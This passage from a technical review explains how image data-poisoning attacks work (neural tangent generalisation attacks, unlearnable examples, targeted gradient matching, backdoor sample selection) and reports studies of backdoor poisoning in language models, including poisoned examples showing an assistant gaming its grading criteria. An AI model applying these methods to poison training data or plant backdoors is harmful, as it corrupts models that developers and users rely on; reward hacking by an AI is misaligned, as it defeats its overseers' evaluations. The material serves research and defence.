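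A network therefore fits a dataset quickly if the labels line up with eigenvectors that have large eigenvalues. A perturbation shared by a whole class speeds up fitting because it makes the images of that class more similar to one another. In the linear model with a shortcut of strength $a$ and a core feature of strength $b$, the kernel between examples $i$ and $j$ is $(a^2+b^2)\,y_iy_j$. The vector of labels is an eigenvector of this kernel matrix, with eigenvalue $n(a^2+b^2)$. Adding a shortcut with $a=3$ to a core feature with $b=1$ raises the eigenvalue from $n$ to $10n$, which gives the tenfold increase in speed found earlier.

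Whether fast learning also ruins accuracy is a separate matter. Written out by eigenvectors, the prediction for a clean image is

$$\bar f_t(x)=\sum_i\,(k_x\cdot v_i)\,(v_i\cdot y)\,\frac{1-e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}}{\lambda_i}.$$

The factor $v_i\cdot y$ measures how well the pattern matches the training labels, and $k_x\cdot v_i$ measures how strongly the pattern appears in the clean image. A fast shortcut has a large eigenvalue and matches the labels well, but it appears weakly or with the wrong sign in clean images. The eigenvalue determines only how fast the network learns the pattern.

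*What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* (Tsilivis and Kempe, 2022) treats each term of this sum, taken at the end of training, as a feature of the network. For photographs of cars and aeroplanes from CIFAR-10, the feature with the fourth-largest eigenvalue seemed to reflect a picture's dominant colour and the fifth to pick out horizontal edges. So a wide network trained on these photographs should learn broad properties like colour early.

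### From the formula to the attack

The poisoner's two-level problem is hard because the perturbations affect clean accuracy only through an entire training run. Yuan and Wu replace that run with the formula. They hold back some clean images $x_m$ for validation and look for perturbations that solve

$$\max_{\delta\in S}\ \sum_m L\big(\bar f_t(x_m),\,y_m\big),\qquad \bar f_t(x_m)=\hat k_m^\top\hat K^{-1}\big(I-e^{-\eta\hat Kt}\big)\,Y.$$

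Here $Y$ is the table of correct training labels. The entries of $\hat K$ are the similarities $k(x_i+\delta_i,\,x_j+\delta_j)$ between perturbed training images, and the entries of $\hat k_m$ are the similarities $k(x_m,\,x_j+\delta_j)$ between a clean validation image and the perturbed training images. The perturbations enter the expression only through these similarities, so the poisoner can differentiate a single expression instead of tracing derivatives back through tens of thousands of updates.

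The surrogate is thus an average over infinitely many infinitely wide networks. Yuan and Wu used two. One has five fully connected layers, and the other has two convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. Both assume gradient descent on the squared loss. The algorithm has four lines:

1. Start with some perturbation for each training image, within the allowed limit.
2. Repeat the next two lines $r$ times. The default is ten.
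3. Compute the kernel matrices from the perturbed images, put them into the formula with the chosen $t$, and find the gradient $G$ of the validation loss with respect to every colour value of every perturbation.
4. Shift each colour value by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in the direction of the sign of $G$, which raises the validation loss, and clip anything that has gone past the limit.

This procedure is called projected gradient ascent, and the clipping is the projection. On CIFAR-10, the limit is 8/255, or about 0.031, and $\alpha$ is 0.003. Ten steps can move a value by at most 0.03, so the clipping has no effect if the perturbations start at zero.

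A single step of the full 8/255 worked almost as well as ten steps for small $t$. With the convolutional surrogate and $t=8$, it left a ResNet-18 at 32.46%, compared with 33.29% for ten steps. Yuan and Wu take this to mean that the validation loss varies smoothly with the perturbations, so the first gradient already points in a good direction.

### Blocks and joint perturbations

Inverting $\hat K$ takes a number of operations proportional to $n^3$, which is too many for a full training set. Yuan and Wu therefore divide the images into blocks of $b$ and run the algorithm on each block as if it were the whole dataset. With 40,000 training images and blocks of 4,000, each of the ten blocks needs a thousandth of the operations of the full inversion, so the total falls by a factor of 100. Several machines can also work on different blocks at once.

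The drawback of using blocks is that images in different blocks can't influence each other's perturbations. Yuan and Wu measured this drawback with the fully connected surrogate at $t=4096$.

| Images per block | Fully connected victim | Small convolutional victim | ResNet-18 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 49.57% | 78.12% | 91.92% | 92.71% |
| 1 | 49.20% | 77.75% | 89.78% | 91.14% |
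| 100 | 37.02% | 69.02% | 80.34% | 83.81% |
| 1,000 | 22.84% | 47.33% | 49.61% | 58.40% |
| 4,000 | 20.63% | 36.05% | 39.68% | 47.36% |

When the algorithm perturbs each image alone, the poison is nearly useless. The formula suggests that this is because a surrogate trained on a single frog image eventually predicts "frog" for every picture, so its errors contain no information about how frogs differ from trucks. A block of 4,000 images contains about 400 from each class, so the algorithm can find changes that together mislead the surrogate about all ten classes.

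An older method, the return favour attack, has a similar weakness. It trains a surrogate, spoils the last layer, and then fits each image to the spoiled network separately. A ResNet-18 trained on the poisoned images still reached 88.76% accuracy, close to the result for blocks of one.

Accuracy was still falling as blocks grew from 1,000 to 4,000 images, so larger blocks would probably make a stronger poison. But computation time also rises quickly, and Yuan and Wu report 3.5 minutes for blocks of 1,000 and 34 minutes for blocks of 4,000. These times are apparently for one block, since the paper gives about five hours for the whole of CIFAR-10.

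### The choice of t

The poisoner first chooses $t$, and the algorithm then finds the perturbations that harm the surrogate most after $t$ steps. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10 with blocks of 4,000.

| Surrogate | Victim | t = 1 | t = 8 | t = 64 | t = 512 | t = 4096 | t = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | ResNet-18 | 34.74% | 33.29% | 34.92% | 44.75% | 52.51% | 81.45% |
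| Convolutional | DenseNet-121 | 43.54% | 37.79% | 40.02% | 50.17% | 59.57% | 83.16% |
| Convolutional | Small convolutional | 41.17% | 40.52% | 42.28% | 47.64% | 48.19% | 65.59% |
| Convolutional | Fully connected | 28.84% | 28.81% | 29.00% | 26.51% | 25.20% | 33.50% |
| Fully connected | ResNet-18 | 39.72% | 37.93% | 36.53% | 39.41% | 39.68% | 89.90% |
| Fully connected | DenseNet-121 | 46.50% | 45.25% | 42.59% | 48.48% | 47.36% | 90.82% |
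| Fully connected | Small convolutional | 48.46% | 46.88% | 44.84% | 43.17% | 36.05% | 77.43% |
| Fully connected | Fully connected | 36.05% | 35.01% | 32.57% | 25.95% | 20.63% | 43.61% |

The trend is clearest in the first row, where the victim is a ResNet-18. The poisons for steps 1, 8 and 64 differ in effectiveness by no more than the variation across the five runs. After step 64 the poison gets steadily weaker, and the infinite-time version lowers the victim's accuracy by only about ten points.

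Infinite time is the worst choice in every row. As $t$ grows, the last factor in the eigenvector sum approaches $1/\lambda_i$, so patterns with tiny eigenvalues, which a network needs an enormous number of steps to learn, can have a large effect on the surrogate. The poison's harm to the surrogate can then depend on patterns that no real victim will train long enough to learn. Yuan and Wu checked this by tracking the fully connected surrogate itself. The infinite-time poison did become the most damaging of the six, but only after about a million steps, long after early stopping would have ended training.

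### Why small t gives simple patterns

Yuan and Wu also found that small values of $t$ produce smooth, low-frequency perturbations, while an infinite $t$ produces fine-grained noise. They relate this to earlier findings that networks learn low-frequency patterns first, known as the frequency principle, though that principle isn't about smoothness in images.

The formula gives a more direct reason. When $t$ is small, $I-e^{-\eta\hat Kt}$ is close to $\eta\hat Kt$, at least for all but the largest eigenvalues. The inverse cancels, which leaves

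$$\bar f_t(x)\approx\eta t\sum_j k(x,\,x_j+\delta_j)\,y_j.$$

Each training image votes for its own label, with a weight equal to its similarity to $x$. Suppose, to keep things simple, that there are two classes labelled +1 and −1 and that the kernel is linear. The gradient of the validation loss with respect to the perturbation $\delta_j$ is then

$$\eta t\,y_j\sum_m \ell'_m\,x_m,$$

where $\ell'_m$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction for validation image $x_m$. The sum is the same for every $j$. All the images of one class therefore get the same perturbation, and the other class gets its negative. At the start of training, this perturbation moves each class towards the average picture of the other. Fine detail mostly cancels in an average of thousands of photographs, so the pattern is smooth.

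This is only an approximation, because real neural tangent kernels aren't linear and CIFAR-10 has ten classes. But it agrees with the reported perfect linear separability of these perturbations, and with the fact that they usually still indicate their original label when added to another image. It also fits Yuan and Wu's results on larger photographs of birds and jellyfish, where the only visible difference between a clean and a poisoned image was the hue. Colour is one of the broad properties that Tsilivis and Kempe found near the top of the kernel's spectrum.

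If this account is right, block size should matter much less at $t=1$ than at $t=4096$, because the training images hardly interact in the small-$t$ formula. Yuan and Wu varied the block size only at $t=4096$.

### Fully connected victims

Fully connected networks respond to $t$ differently. With the fully connected surrogate, a victim of the same design fell from 36.05% at $t=1$ to 20.63% at $t=4096$, and a variant with ReLU activations fell from 40.08% to 25.95%. The same trend was much weaker with the convolutional surrogate. Infinite time still worked poorly with the fully connected surrogate, leaving the two victims at 43.61% and 46.80%.

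Yuan and Wu's explanation is that convolutional networks need fewer images to reach the same accuracy. A poison for such a network therefore has to act sooner, whereas a poison for a slower learner can use a pattern that takes longer to learn but does more harm.

Two of the paper's results don't fit well. When the surrogate was fully connected, the small convolutional victim did worst at $t=4096$, with 36.05% accuracy compared with 48.46% at $t=1$. And on the birds and jellyfish, fully connected victims were hurt most by small $t$, like the other victims. With the fully connected surrogate, their accuracy was 76.60% at $t=1$ and 72.40% at $t=8$, but 88.80% at $t=4096$, close to the clean accuracy of 91.60%.

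The length of training may matter as much as the architecture. The fully connected victim trained for 50 epochs on only about 2,400 bird and jellyfish images, so it processed roughly a thirtieth as many images as it did on CIFAR-10. Such short training may end before a poison made for step 4,096 takes effect. The photographs and the size limit on perturbations also differed, so this comparison doesn't isolate a single cause either.

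### Timing as evidence about speed

The best test of timing alone used the surrogate formula as the victim. Yuan and Wu computed poisons for several values of $t$ and then evaluated a second wide network at various points in its training, for 1,200 combinations of depth and starting-weight variance. Poisons made for a small $t$ did more harm early in training and those made for a large $t$ did more harm late, so in this idealised setting the poisoner can choose when the poison takes effect.

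For real networks, the results support the modest claim that a poison has to rely on patterns the victim will learn before training ends. They don't show that patterns learned faster always make better poisons, since $t=1$ was never the best choice in the table. The best finite value of $t$ was 8 or 64 for the two large convolutional networks and 4,096 for fully connected networks on CIFAR-10.

Changing $t$ affects the poison's pattern as well as the speed at which networks learn it. A poison for step 1 has a different pattern from one for step 4,096, and a smooth pattern might survive the random shifts of data augmentation better whatever its learning speed. Yuan and Wu applied such shifts when they trained ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, but apparently not, from their description, when they trained the smaller networks. They also did not report how quickly the victims' training loss fell for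 each value of $t$, so the comparison lacks a direct measurement of learning speed. They have released the poisons for $t=1$ and for the best $t$ with each surrogate, so others could fill at least part of this gap with little work.

Large $t$ may instead fail on a ResNet-18 because the formula predicts that network's behaviour poorly. The formula assumes a constant kernel, which is fairly safe for the first few steps, when any network's kernel is still close to its starting value. The errors build up as the real kernel changes. A fully connected victim resembles the surrogate more closely, so the prediction should stay useful for longer, and larger values of $t$ should work better. These errors would produce much the same table even if early learning had no special importance.

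Although this poison acts early, it doesn't stop the network from learning about the pictures. The experiments with refitted last layers showed that a ResNet-18 trained on it keeps improving its features throughout training. This is less surprising if the perturbations do move each class towards the average of the others, since the poison then consists partly of real features with the wrong labels.

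### What the infinite-width theory leaves out

In an infinitely wide network of this kind, the similarities between images are fixed before training starts, and training only changes how the network uses them. Ordinary networks also learn features, meaning they change which images they treat as similar. Tsilivis and Kempe tracked the kernel of a deep convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and found that its direction changed considerably at the beginning of training and more slowly afterwards, while its size kept growing late in training.

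Critics call the constant-kernel regime "lazy training" and argue that it may be too simple to describe realistic networks. Lee and colleagues reply with experiments in which the linear approximation closely matched networks of practical size, including a wide residual network. But their theorem requires a learning rate below a threshold, and Yuan and Wu trained their ResNet-18 with an initial learning rate of 0.1, momentum, small batches and cross-entropy loss. There is little reason to expect the formula to predict that network's accuracy well.

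The attack works even when the surrogate predicts the victim inaccurately, because the poisoner only needs perturbations that harm many networks at once. Yuan and Wu give three reasons why a very wide surrogate should be good for finding them. First, it averages over all possible starting parameters, so the perturbations can't depend on the quirks of one network. Second, its loss seems to vary more smoothly with the training images. They support this by measuring the curvature of the loss for networks of increasing width. Third, wide networks can approximate any function. This last reason is weak, because two networks that can represent the same functions may still learn them in a different order, and the attack exploits that order.

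The convolutional surrogate has no pooling layers, which combine responses from different positions in the image. Yuan and Wu left them out because the kernel for pooling takes a lot of computation. An infinitely wide convolutional network with no pooling behaves much like a fully connected one, which they think is why the two surrogates make similar perturbations. Without pooling, neither surrogate captures the way a ResNet-18 averages responses over the whole image.

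### The attack against newer poisons

The attack's results were impressive in 2021, when the strongest earlier competitor, DeepConfuse, left a ResNet-18 at 41.10% accuracy and took five to seven days to compute. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (Hapuarachchi and Xiong, 2026) reviews how the attack has held up since then and reports new comparisons on CIFAR-10.

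The first experiment used a ResNet-50 pretrained on other images, then trained for 30 epochs at a low learning rate without data augmentation. The second used a VGG-19 adversarially trained with a perturbation limit of 4/255.

| Poison | Pretrained ResNet-50 | VGG-19 with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising | 30.76% | 72.41% |
| One-pixel | 32.21% | 12.20% |
| DeepConfuse | 40.21% | 84.91% |
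| Yu and colleagues' synthetic noise | 47.30% | 85.84% |
| Error-minimising, hardened | 52.88% | 51.09% |
| Neural tangent generalisation attack | 55.32% | 83.41% |
| Autoregressive | 57.95% | 79.94% |
| Error-maximising | 76.56% | 85.11% |

Five of the other seven poisons harmed the ResNet-50 more than the neural tangent attack did. The exact order is uncertain, since the review gives one figure per poison and some gaps are only two or three points. Pretraining also seems to affect some poisons much more than others. Error-maximising and autoregressive noise were the weakest here, but they were the two strongest poisons in Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' 2023 comparison, where the ResNet-18 started from random parameters. The neural tangent attack was the weakest in that comparison, so it did poorly in both.

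Adversarial training almost completely defeats the attack. With it, the VGG-19 reached 83.41% accuracy, compared with about 85% for clean data. Hapuarachchi and Xiong suggest using an adversarially trained surrogate, as the hardened error-minimising method does. This would be difficult within the present theory because the formula requires the images and the kernel to stay fixed. Adversarial training changes the images at every step, and Tsilivis and Kempe found that it also moves the kernel further than ordinary training does.

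Simple changes to the images also counter the poison. *Nonlinear Transformations Against Unlearnable Datasets* (2024), an earlier paper from the same group, added altered copies of the images to the poisoned training set, using operations such as blurring and changes to the colour channels. Test accuracy rose from 39.24% to 87.38%. Projecting out the most label-predictive directions, a linear method, also recovers much of the lost accuracy. Work cited by Hapuarachchi and Xiong found that greyscale conversion and JPEG compression weaken the poison too. It makes sense that colour changes help if much of the perturbation is a shift in hue. Hapuarachchi and Xiong propose searching for the mixture of red, green and blue that best cancels the poison, but don't report finding one. They also note that a linear classifier can easily sort the perturbed images, which could reveal the poison.

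The attack also no longer compares well on computing time. The review cites a measurement of 5.2 hours, against about half an hour for error-maximising noise under the same conditions.

Published accuracies for this poison vary a good deal with the training recipe, even for a single architecture. Yuan and Wu's strongest poison, the single-step version, reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy to 32.46%, while Sandoval-Segura and colleagues got 40.78%. Zhu and colleagues' network peaked at 45.01% and then ended training at about 25% or lower. The perturbations may differ as well, because the released CIFAR-10 files labelled "best" use $t=4096$ for the fully connected surrogate and $t=8$ for the convolutional one. These two poisons are quite different, and readers can't tell which one was tested unless the comparison names the file.

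## Where the link weakens: mixed data, pretrained networks and other kinds of poison

Most of the evidence that fast-learned poisons do more harm comes from networks trained from random parameters on only poisoned images. Few real victims train that way, since scrapers usually combine photographs from many sources and practitioners often start from a pretrained network. Some poisoners also have a narrower goal than low accuracy, such as an error on one chosen image. In these cases, a quickly learned feature can have a very different effect.

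### When part of the training set is clean

Yu and colleagues' synthetic noise reduces a ResNet-18's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 13.54% when it covers every training image. When they added it to only a random share of the images, the network did about as well as one trained on just the remaining clean images. With 80% of the images poisoned, accuracy was 86.3%, compared with 86.5% for a network trained on the clean 20% alone. With half poisoned, it was 92.9%, compared with 92.4% for the clean half alone.

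Although the poison did not ruin the model, it has worked if the owner only wanted to keep the photographs from being useful, because the scraper gained nothing by including them.

The poison is still destructive when it covers whole classes. Yu and colleagues poisoned every image in one, three or five of the ten classes. Accuracy was between 0.6% and 2.9% on the poisoned classes and stayed above 93% on the others. So the overall share of poisoned data matters less than whether the network sees any clean images of the same class. The poison is therefore more useful to someone who can alter every photograph of their own face than to someone whose friends have already posted a few unaltered ones.

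The linear model with two features shows why clean examples are so effective. A poisoned example has the coordinates $ay$ and $by$, and a clean one has 0 and $by$. To fit both exactly, the weights must satisfy

$$aw_1+bw_2=1\quad\text{and}\quad bw_2=1,$$

so $w_1=0$. One clean example is enough to leave the shortcut with no weight at the end of training, although getting there can take a long time. With $a=3$, $b=1$ and 80% of examples poisoned, gradient descent removes one part of the error at a rate of about 8, mainly by using the shortcut. It removes the rest at a rate of about 0.18, compared with 1 on clean data.

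Liu and colleagues derive a similar slowdown for deep networks. Let $\alpha$ be the poisoned share of the data, and let $L_c$ and $L_u$ be the average losses on the clean and poisoned images. A small gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the clean loss by

$$\Delta L_c=-\eta\,\nabla L_c\cdot\big[\alpha\nabla L_u+(1-\alpha)\nabla L_c\big].$$

If the two gradients are perpendicular, the first product is zero and

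$$\Delta L_c=-\eta(1-\alpha)\lVert\nabla L_c\rVert^2.$$

The network then learns from the clean images as if the poisoned ones were absent, but more slowly. When 80% of the images are poisoned, the factor is 0.2, close to the 0.18 in the linear model.

The assumption that the gradients are perpendicular is only partly true. Liu and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between clean and poisoned gradients and found that it was within 0.1 of zero by the tenth epoch for all eight poisons. But for autoregressive noise it stayed above 0.97 for the first four epochs. A poison whose gradients diverge from the clean ones this late should be of some use to the victim when mixed with clean data.

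Their accuracy figures fit this prediction. For each poison, the table shows how early the gradient diverged and the test accuracy when 90% of the images were poisoned.

| Poison | First epoch with similarity below 0.5 | Test accuracy, 90% poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising | 1 | 70.37% |
| Yu and colleagues' synthetic noise | 1 | 74.30% |
| Neural tangent generalisation attack | 2 | 71.49% |
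| Perturbation-induced linearisation | 2 | 76.97% |
| Error-minimising, hardened | 3 | 74.86% |
| Error-maximising | 4 | 80.40% |
| Autoregressive | 5 | 79.55% |
| Self-ensemble protection | 5 | 82.47% |

The clean tenth alone gave 68.78%. The rank correlation between the two columns of figures is about 0.86, so learning speed still predicts something in mixed data. What it predicts is how completely the poisoned share goes to waste. Error-minimising noise added less than two points to what the clean tenth achieved, and self-ensemble protection added nearly 14. None of the eight did any net harm. (Yu and colleagues got 82.6% from a clean tenth, so these figures depend heavily on the training recipe.)

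### Blurring the classes instead

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, designed a poison specifically for mixtures. The Bayes error is the error rate of the best possible classifier, which is above zero whenever the same input could belong to more than one class. They estimate it by letting similar images vote. The estimated probability that image $x_i$ belongs to class $c$ is

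$$\hat p(c\mid x_i)=\frac{\sum_{j\neq i}[y_j=c]\,s(x_i,x_j)}{\sum_{j\neq i}s(x_i,x_j)},$$

where $[y_j=c]$ is 1 if image $j$ has label $c$ and 0 otherwise, and $s$ measures how similar two images look to a ResNet-18. The estimated Bayes error is the average of $1-\max_c\hat p(c\mid x_i)$. The method shifts the images by up to 8/255 to raise this number, which pushes the classes into each other instead of marking each one with a pattern.

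On CIFAR-10, the estimate rose from 0.0565 to 0.2453. A ResNet-18 trained only on the poisoned data reached 28.12% accuracy, compared with 20.50% for error-minimising noise in the same paper, so the Bayes-error poison is weaker when all the data is poisoned. It was stronger when only half the data was poisoned, lowering accuracy to 69.68%. Error-minimising noise left accuracy at 92.51%, slightly above the 91.16% from training on the clean half alone.

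This is the clearest case of a poison that ranks badly under full poisoning and well in a mixture, but the explanation is less convincing than the result. A Bayes error of 0.25 means that a classifier could be right about 75% of the time on the poisoned images. It doesn't limit accuracy on clean images, and overlap between classes can't alone explain a figure as low as 28.12%. Perhaps the method gives each image real features of other classes under its original label, as error-maximising poisons do. But in Yu and colleagues' half-poisoned experiment, error-maximising images left accuracy at 92.2%, against 92.4% for the clean half alone. A drop of more than 20 points from a similar change would be surprising, and another laboratory should repeat the experiment.

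The word "provably" is also stronger than the theorem justifies. The theorem guarantees that the estimated Bayes error will not fall if the optimisation steps are small enough, but it does not cover the accuracy of a trained network.

### Networks that already know something

In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained networks on poisoned CIFAR-10, starting either from random parameters or from parameters already trained on ImageNet. They let every layer of the pretrained networks change. On clean data, the pretrained ResNet-18 reached 84.10% accuracy.

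| Poison | ResNet-18, random start | ResNet-18, pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues' transferable noise | 10.67% | 82.72% |
| Game-theoretic noise | 13.25% | 23.17% |
| Yu and colleagues' synthetic noise | 13.54% | 54.20% |
| Error-minimising, hardened | 15.18% | 74.46% |
| Error-minimising | 16.42% | 61.82% |

These five poisons perform within six points of each other when the network starts from random weights. When it is pretrained, they range from nearly useless to still quite damaging, and the poison that worked best from random weights works worst. The game-theoretic method, which trains a perturbation generator against a surrogate, remained effective on this network but left a pretrained ResNet-50 with 71.42% accuracy.

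Li and colleagues argue that a pretrained network already has features for recognising objects, so it can connect those to the labels instead of relying on the perturbation. In support, they found that test accuracy fell steadily as they replaced the pretrained layers with random ones, a few at a time. They also added up how far the parameters moved during training. In a randomly initialised network, the parameters moved much less on error-minimising noise than on clean data, while in a pretrained network they moved about as far on both. As the pretrained network trained on the noise, its accuracy on clean test images rose along with its training accuracy.

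The learning rate may account for part of the gap. The pretrained networks used a rate of 0.001, a hundredth of the rate in many experiments with randomly initialized networks, and Zhu and colleagues found that low rates weaken poisons even without pretraining.

Pretraining can have this effect without slowing the shortcut, just by giving the core feature a head start. In the two-layer version of the model with two features, both weights began at 0.0001 and the core feature ended up supplying 0.15% of the output. Suppose pretraining has raised the core weight to 0.1. The shortcut still grows three times as fast, but the core weight needs to grow only about eightfold before the network fits the labels, and the core feature then supplies about 83% of the output. So a poison's learning speed matters only relative to how soon the victim can use the real features, which depends on the victim's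 training history as well as on the data.

Li and colleagues then built a poison for pretrained victims, called BAIT. Let $x^i$ be an image of class $i$ and $\delta^j$ the perturbation belonging to class $j$. The poisoner solves

$$\min_\delta\ \mathbb{E}\big[L(f_\theta(x^i+\delta^j),\,y^j)\big],\qquad i\neq j,$$

where the parameters $\theta$ come from training a pretrained surrogate on images that carry their own class's perturbation and their correct labels. Error-minimising noise only has to help the network classify a frog as a frog, which a pretrained surrogate can do anyway. Under BAIT's objective, the truck perturbation has to make a frog look like a truck to the network, so it must be strong enough to override the picture. Training starts with the wrong class that the surrogate finds most plausible and ends with the least plausible one.

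BAIT reduced the accuracy of the pretrained ResNet-18 to 14.40% and that of three other pretrained convolutional networks to between 14.82% and 22.14%. The change of objective seems to explain this, because when Li and colleagues also used a pretrained surrogate to make error-minimising noise, the victim's accuracy fell only from 61.82% to 59.84%. But BAIT uses one perturbation per class, which a scraper can recover from a single original photograph, and it loses most of its effect when clean images are mixed in. With 90% of the images poisoned, the pretrained network reached 71.88%, which was lower than with any of the five other poisons tested but still above the 67.57% it reached when trained on the clean tenth alone.

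Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, found that the poison's effect depends heavily on which pretrained layers the victim can change. They froze two of the four blocks of a pretrained ResNet-18 and trained the rest on poisoned CIFAR-10.

| Poison | First two blocks frozen | Last two blocks frozen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.54% | 93.42% |
| Autoregressive | 79.27% | 12.41% |
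| Neural tangent generalisation attack | 67.12% | 14.57% |
| Error-minimising | 64.93% | 43.15% |
| Error-minimising, hardened | 45.76% | 24.83% |

When the last two blocks were frozen, autoregressive noise worked about as well as it does on an untrained network, even though those blocks kept their pretrained object features. Good features are evidently not enough to protect a network whose early layers can still learn to detect the perturbation.

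Wang and colleagues attribute the protection to frequency. Most of the energy in natural images is in slow changes across the picture, while the perturbations have relatively more in fine detail, so early layers trained on natural images respond weakly to the perturbations. In frozen blocks, the features of clean and poisoned images had a cosine similarity above 0.98. This explanation seems plausible, but the results for autoregressive noise suggest a more specific cause. A network detects that noise most easily with small filters matched to each class's rule, and a frozen early layer can't learn them.

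A poisoner who knows the victim's exact pretrained weights can compute a perturbation that gets past these layers. In one such test, accuracy fell to 28%, but it was 45% or higher when the victim started from different pretrained weights.

### Poisons aimed at one image

A targeted poison is meant to make the network misclassify one particular test image, which the poisoner does not alter. No shortcut can do this directly, because the target image contains no perturbation for the network to recognise. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, studied a method called gradient matching, in which the poisoner perturbs a small part of the training set, usually less than 1%. If $x_t$ is the target and $y_{\text{adv}}$ the wrong label the poisoner wants for it, the perturbed images should satisfy

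$$\nabla L(x_t,y_{\text{adv}})\approx\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i\in P}\nabla L(x_i+\delta_i,y_i),$$

where $P$ is the set of poisoned images. Training on them then moves the parameters roughly as training on the mislabelled target would.

Yang and colleagues made 500 such poisons for CIFAR-10 and searched for the smallest subset that made the attack succeed. They call a subset effective if the attack succeeds with it alone and fails without it. Only 8% of the poisons, or about 40 images, were effective when the victim trained from scratch, compared with about 90% when the victim trained only the last layer of a pretrained network. So pretraining protects against most availability poisons but makes the individual images in a targeted attack far more likely to work.

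The number of dimensions explains much of this difference. A perturbation can influence a last layer by matching only that layer's gradient, but to influence a whole network it has to match a gradient with millions of components, and keep matching it as the parameters change. Yang and colleagues argue that this is possible only for images near a sharp region of the loss, where a small perturbation can change the gradient a lot.

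The effective poisons are distinguished by their isolation rather than by how hard they are to learn. Each one's gradient moves away from its own class towards the target's gradient, but the poisons start from different images and take different paths, so after a few epochs their gradients resemble neither those of their own class nor each other. The ineffective poisons stay clustered together. During training, the effective poisons could lie among images of their own class, among those of the target's class, or on the boundary. Discarding the images with the highest loss or the lowest confidence therefore removed many clean images and missed many effective poisons. For this kind of attack, the direction in which an image pushes the parameters matters more than how soon the network fits it.

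### Easy triggers on hard images

A backdoor depends on a shortcut, since the network must learn to associate the trigger with the poisoner's chosen label. Triggers are usually easy to learn, and *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) notes that networks generally learn poisoned images more easily than clean ones, which some detection methods exploit. But how well the network learns a trigger also depends on which images carry it.

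Xia, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks*, measured this by counting forgetting events, which happen when the network gives a training image its assigned label at one check and a different label at the next. They trained a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 with one poisoned image for every 20 clean ones. The network never forgot 66.1% of the poisoned images, forgot 17.0% once, and forgot 16.9% at least twice. *Explore the Effect of Data Selection on Poison Efficiency in Backdoor Attacks* (2023) found that a similar share, about 62%, had no forgetting events.

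Xia and colleagues then removed poisoned images in order, starting with the least forgotten. Removing the first 40% hardly affected the backdoor, but its success rate fell quickly beyond 60%, when they began removing forgettable images. Random removal weakened the backdoor from the start. By repeatedly dropping the least forgotten images and drawing replacements, they matched the success of random selection with 47% to 75% as many poisoned images. The comparison looks fair, because they gave both methods the same computing time and compared the best of 30 random selections with the best of three runs of their method.

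Adding more poisoned images increased the number that the network never forgot, but the number it forgot more than once stayed about the same. Xia and colleagues think the trigger is so easy that, with more copies, the network learns it before differences between the images can matter. If so, fast learning makes most of a backdoor's training images redundant.

*Wicked Oddities* (2024) gives a reason why triggers work better on hard images. It studies clean-label backdoors, where the poisoned images come from the poisoner's chosen class and keep their correct labels. The network can fit an ordinary image of that class from its real features, so the trigger does little to reduce the loss. When an image is odd and has a high loss, the trigger is the easier way to reduce it. In the experiments, poisoning hard images gave a higher success rate than poisoning random ones. Gradient starvation can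 therefore also work against the poisoner, when real features keep the network from learning the shortcut.

When there are very few poisoned images, their variety is worth considering as well as their difficulty. *Diversity Matters* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that scoring images one by one tends to select several that resemble each other. Its method ignores difficulty, selects different kinds of image, and works well at very low poisoning rates. However, its backdoors change the labels, so the network can't fit even easy poisoned images from their real features, and difficulty may matter less.

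### Language models count examples

In image classification, researchers usually describe a poison by the share of the data it covers, but for language models the number of poisoned examples seems to be the better measure. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to produce a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, regardless of how much clean text they trained on.

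The same study measured learning speed by counting the poisoned examples a model had seen before the backdoor worked. Models needed to see more poisoned examples when each batch contained more of them. This would make sense if similar examples in one batch push the parameters in much the same direction, so that each adds less than it would in a separate update. Further training on clean text did not remove the backdoor.

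In 161 fine-tuning runs on a four-billion-parameter model, *SilentCall* (2026) likewise found that the number of poisoned examples determined whether a backdoor took hold, and that the training loss did not show when this had happened. This is a problem for any explanation based on loss curves, because two runs can fit their training data equally well but learn different things.

A model can also learn a poison without showing it in its answers. *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* (2025) tested models that write out their reasoning before answering. With 40 poisoned examples, none of the planted substitutions appeared in the reasoning. With 160, each of the three basic substitutions appeared in 72.5% to 90% of the relevant cases, but only 11.88% of the final answers were poisoned. These results come from the training examples themselves, where the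 poison should be strongest.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can make a poison work. Their main experiment used Qwen3-8B, an open language model with eight billion parameters. They told one copy to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers, for prompts from a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. They then fine-tuned a second copy on these lists and asked it ordinary questions.

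The second copy never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists, which the unaltered model had written for other users, it answered in German 72.0% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps had no effect. Training on 20 times as many poisoned lists, still without clean data, produced German answers at most 4.0% of the time. With the training set fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned and was zero when all or none were.

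Three other experiments show the same pattern:

- **Bird names.** The poisoned examples answered Michael's requests for a bird with names that went out of use after the 1830s. With 600 of these alone, at most 10.0% of the model's other answers to Michael sounded like the 19th century. With 20,000 clean examples added, 71.9% did.
- **Reward hacking.** The poisoned examples showed an assistant gaming its grading criteria under a prompt that asked for this. Training on them alone produced misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that prompt, against 4.3% for the untrained model. When they made up only a fifth of the data, the rate was 15.7%. It stayed near the untrained level under an ordinary prompt.
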